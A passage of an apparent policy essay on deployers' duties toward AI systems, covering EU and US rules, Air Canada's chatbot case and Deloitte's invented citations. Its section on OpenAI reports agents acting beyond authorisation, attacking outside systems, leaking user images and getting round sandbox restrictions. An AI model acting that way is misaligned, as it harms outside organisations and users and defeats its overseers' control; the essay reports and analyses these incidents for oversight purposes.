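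"Reason to consider" is a low bar, since the deployer need not wait for proof. The duty would not cover the office's tax drafts, which are not high-risk, but it would cover a system that ranks applicants for clerk jobs. If the manager noticed that the system kept ranking well-qualified people with career gaps last, the office would have to stop using the ranking while someone investigated. A manager who never opens the rejected applications may never have reason to suspect a problem, although she would be neglecting the duty to monitor. The paragraph sets no condition for resuming use. Like the rest of Article 26, it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

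US federal agencies already have a duty to stop. The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply. Its main requirements concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, compare its expected benefits with the existing process, monitor it for harm and, where appropriate, let people appeal. It must also periodically train and assess operators on the particular system they use, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.

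If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Intelligence agencies are exempt. The memorandum covers part of each of the five tests, but each agency decides how much operator training is enough.

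The deadline passed on April 3, 2026, with mixed results, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

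The memorandum still governed federal AI in August 2026, when OPM, the government's personnel office, explained how it applies to hiring. OPM generally does not regard AI that helps evaluate applicants as high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. The use is high-impact if officials simply approve the output, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

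Another weakness of OPM's reading is that it lets an agency avoid the high-impact rules by relying on a competent reviewer, when those rules would have required the agency to train and assess that reviewer. An official who believes he reviews each record independently may be following the ranking, and the agency might never find out. Green's warning that human oversight can serve as cover for a poor system applies here, although an agency could avoid the problem by testing its reviewers anyway.

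### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights at full fare, and the airline then refused the refund. In the small claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

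Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal did not hold that using a chatbot was careless in itself.

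Air Canada could have foreseen that the chatbot might misstate a fare rule and that a grieving customer would overpay as a result. An employee with no special skill could have caught the error by comparing the answer with the page it linked to. The harm was reversible with a refund, but the airline refused to give one. A plain link to the page would have been a better alternative, because it would have given customers the right rule.

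It is less clear whether Air Canada left the misleading answer online after being warned about it. On February 8, 2023, an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the same answer stayed online for months afterwards, the airline's conduct was worse than its original mistake, but the tribunal did not have to decide whether this happened. Mondaq's *A word of caution* points out that the chatbot may have given scripted replies without using AI. The case is therefore better evidence about deployers' duties than about AI. If the reply was scripted, the airline had even less excuse, because reading the script once would have exposed the mistake.

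### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 the Australian government published Deloitte's review of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes how an academic, Christopher Rudge, found errors in the A$440,000 review, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

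Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. It acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. On August 22, the department passed a journalist's enquiry about the errors to Deloitte and asked for an urgent response. The department later complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. It asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed.

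Deloitte had the expertise to prevent this failure. It advises other companies on AI and tells them that people must always review the output. By 2025, courts had been penalising lawyers for invented citations for two years. Any employee with access to a library catalogue could have found the false citations in Deloitte's review, but nobody checked. The possible gain was also small, since the tools saved some formatting work on a review whose value depended on its credibility.

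Rudge argued that the recommendations could no longer be trusted because AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte stood by them, and the department did not change them. The known errors do not fully support Rudge's conclusion, because they were in the citations and the case summary, not in the analysis of the code. But they are evidence that Deloitte's quality control failed, and readers cannot tell how well it worked on the rest of the report. Somebody would have to recheck the analysis to determine whether the recommendations can be trusted.

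A corrected version appeared on October 3, six weeks after the journalist's enquiry and after a review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version on February 3, 2026, to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The letters give no sign that Deloitte kept using the tools in the same way after the warning, so the case is mainly one of initial carelessness. It also shows that a client can't apply any of the five tests to AI use that nobody has disclosed.

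### Agents that acted without their developer's knowledge

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' websites and systems during training and tests. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents, and its staff were as expert in such systems as any operators are likely to be, but they did not know what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's public list of incidents grew to 19. Most dated from May or June, but the company identified or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* (2026). OpenAI found three of four June incidents only in August or September.

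The search for past incidents began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the search involved about 50 petabytes of data and that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by early October. OpenAI regards the July attack as the most severe case it has identified.

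OpenAI paused training after that attack and again in September (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also reportedly cancelled the planned release of a new model after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

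Some of the effects could not be fully undone. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (2026) reports that agents posted to outside websites 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI had most of them removed, but it could not notify the people affected because it had already separated the images from users' accounts to protect their privacy.

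OpenAI was arguably careless before July. It found many of the incidents by searching records it already held, so it could have looked earlier, or run fewer agents until it could look. It conceded that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". In its defence, nobody can read 50 petabytes, and it is easier to search for misconduct after one case has shown what to look for.

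In Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), Selena Deckelmann, a senior executive at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and was among the organisations affected, said that OpenAI must not only admit that agents behave unpredictably but also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the risks. Although she speaks for an injured party, her argument is sound. A deployer's inability to predict or observe what a system does is a reason to restrict the system and does not excuse the deployer.

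Most of the known incidents happened before July, so they don't show that OpenAI ignored the Hugging Face attack and carried on. Employees had warned its leaders about internal security for years, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), but those warnings mostly concerned access to confidential information rather than the conduct of agents.

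The September incident is more troubling because it followed the first pause and the safeguards OpenAI had added. OpenAI paused training again, cut off internet access, had agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on October 1. The latest incident on its public list dates from October 6, so the new safeguards did not end the problem. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

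Experts who build a system may therefore not know what it is doing. OpenAI's researchers knew how to train an agent, but someone also had to observe what many agents did and recognise misconduct in time. The staff lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access to the decision situation. A highly qualified person can lack this as easily as a beginner, and an examination in machine learning would not have revealed the gap.

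### Whether the tests forbid all early use

Critics of such tests object that no deployer can have evidence of how a system performs in a particular use before first using it that way. People also discover many failures only by using a system, so a deployer cannot name them all in advance. If every deployment had to pass all five tests at the start, no deployer, including the tax office, could ever begin.

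The usual reply is to deploy in stages, starting where the stakes are low and actions can be reversed. For a month, the system could draft returns that the clerk also prepares by hand, and the office would release only the clerk's versions. This would put no client at risk, and the head would learn how often the system makes mistakes and which ones the clerk notices. The office could then release real drafts for people with one payslip, holding each for a day, and add nurses once it had reworked enough of their returns. The tests would apply to each stage separately, so the head would not need evidence about shipping companies to start with people who have one payslip.

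M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies must still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

Staging answers the objection for most office work, but it can fail in several ways. A small trial reveals little about rare disasters. A sample of 300 error-free returns can show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. A trial can also end before its mistakes come to light. If the tax authority audits the nurse's return two years later, a three-month trial will already have ended with a satisfied client and a good report.

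Trials may also become permanent. The US government reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, most of them in pilots or earlier stages, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many of these are not high-impact, and new systems often belong in an early stage. But M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could keep a high-impact system under the exemption for a long time. A fixed end date and a named person who must decide whether to continue would make this harder.

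Some uses of AI have no low-stakes stage. The first time an autonomous weapon selects a target in combat, a mistake can kill someone. Simulations and exercises can come earlier, but they cannot reproduce everything an enemy might do. Staged deployment then only postpones the hard decision about whether to use the weapon in combat, and if the evidence from exercises is too weak, the responsible choice is not to use it there.

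The incidents at OpenAI happened during training and testing, which are supposed to come before any risk to the public. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part, and most learned of the incidents months later. Training and testing are low-risk only if the system cannot reach anything outside its isolated environment, which becomes harder to guarantee as agents get better at getting around restrictions. Deployers therefore have to test the barriers as well as the system before a first trial, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October.
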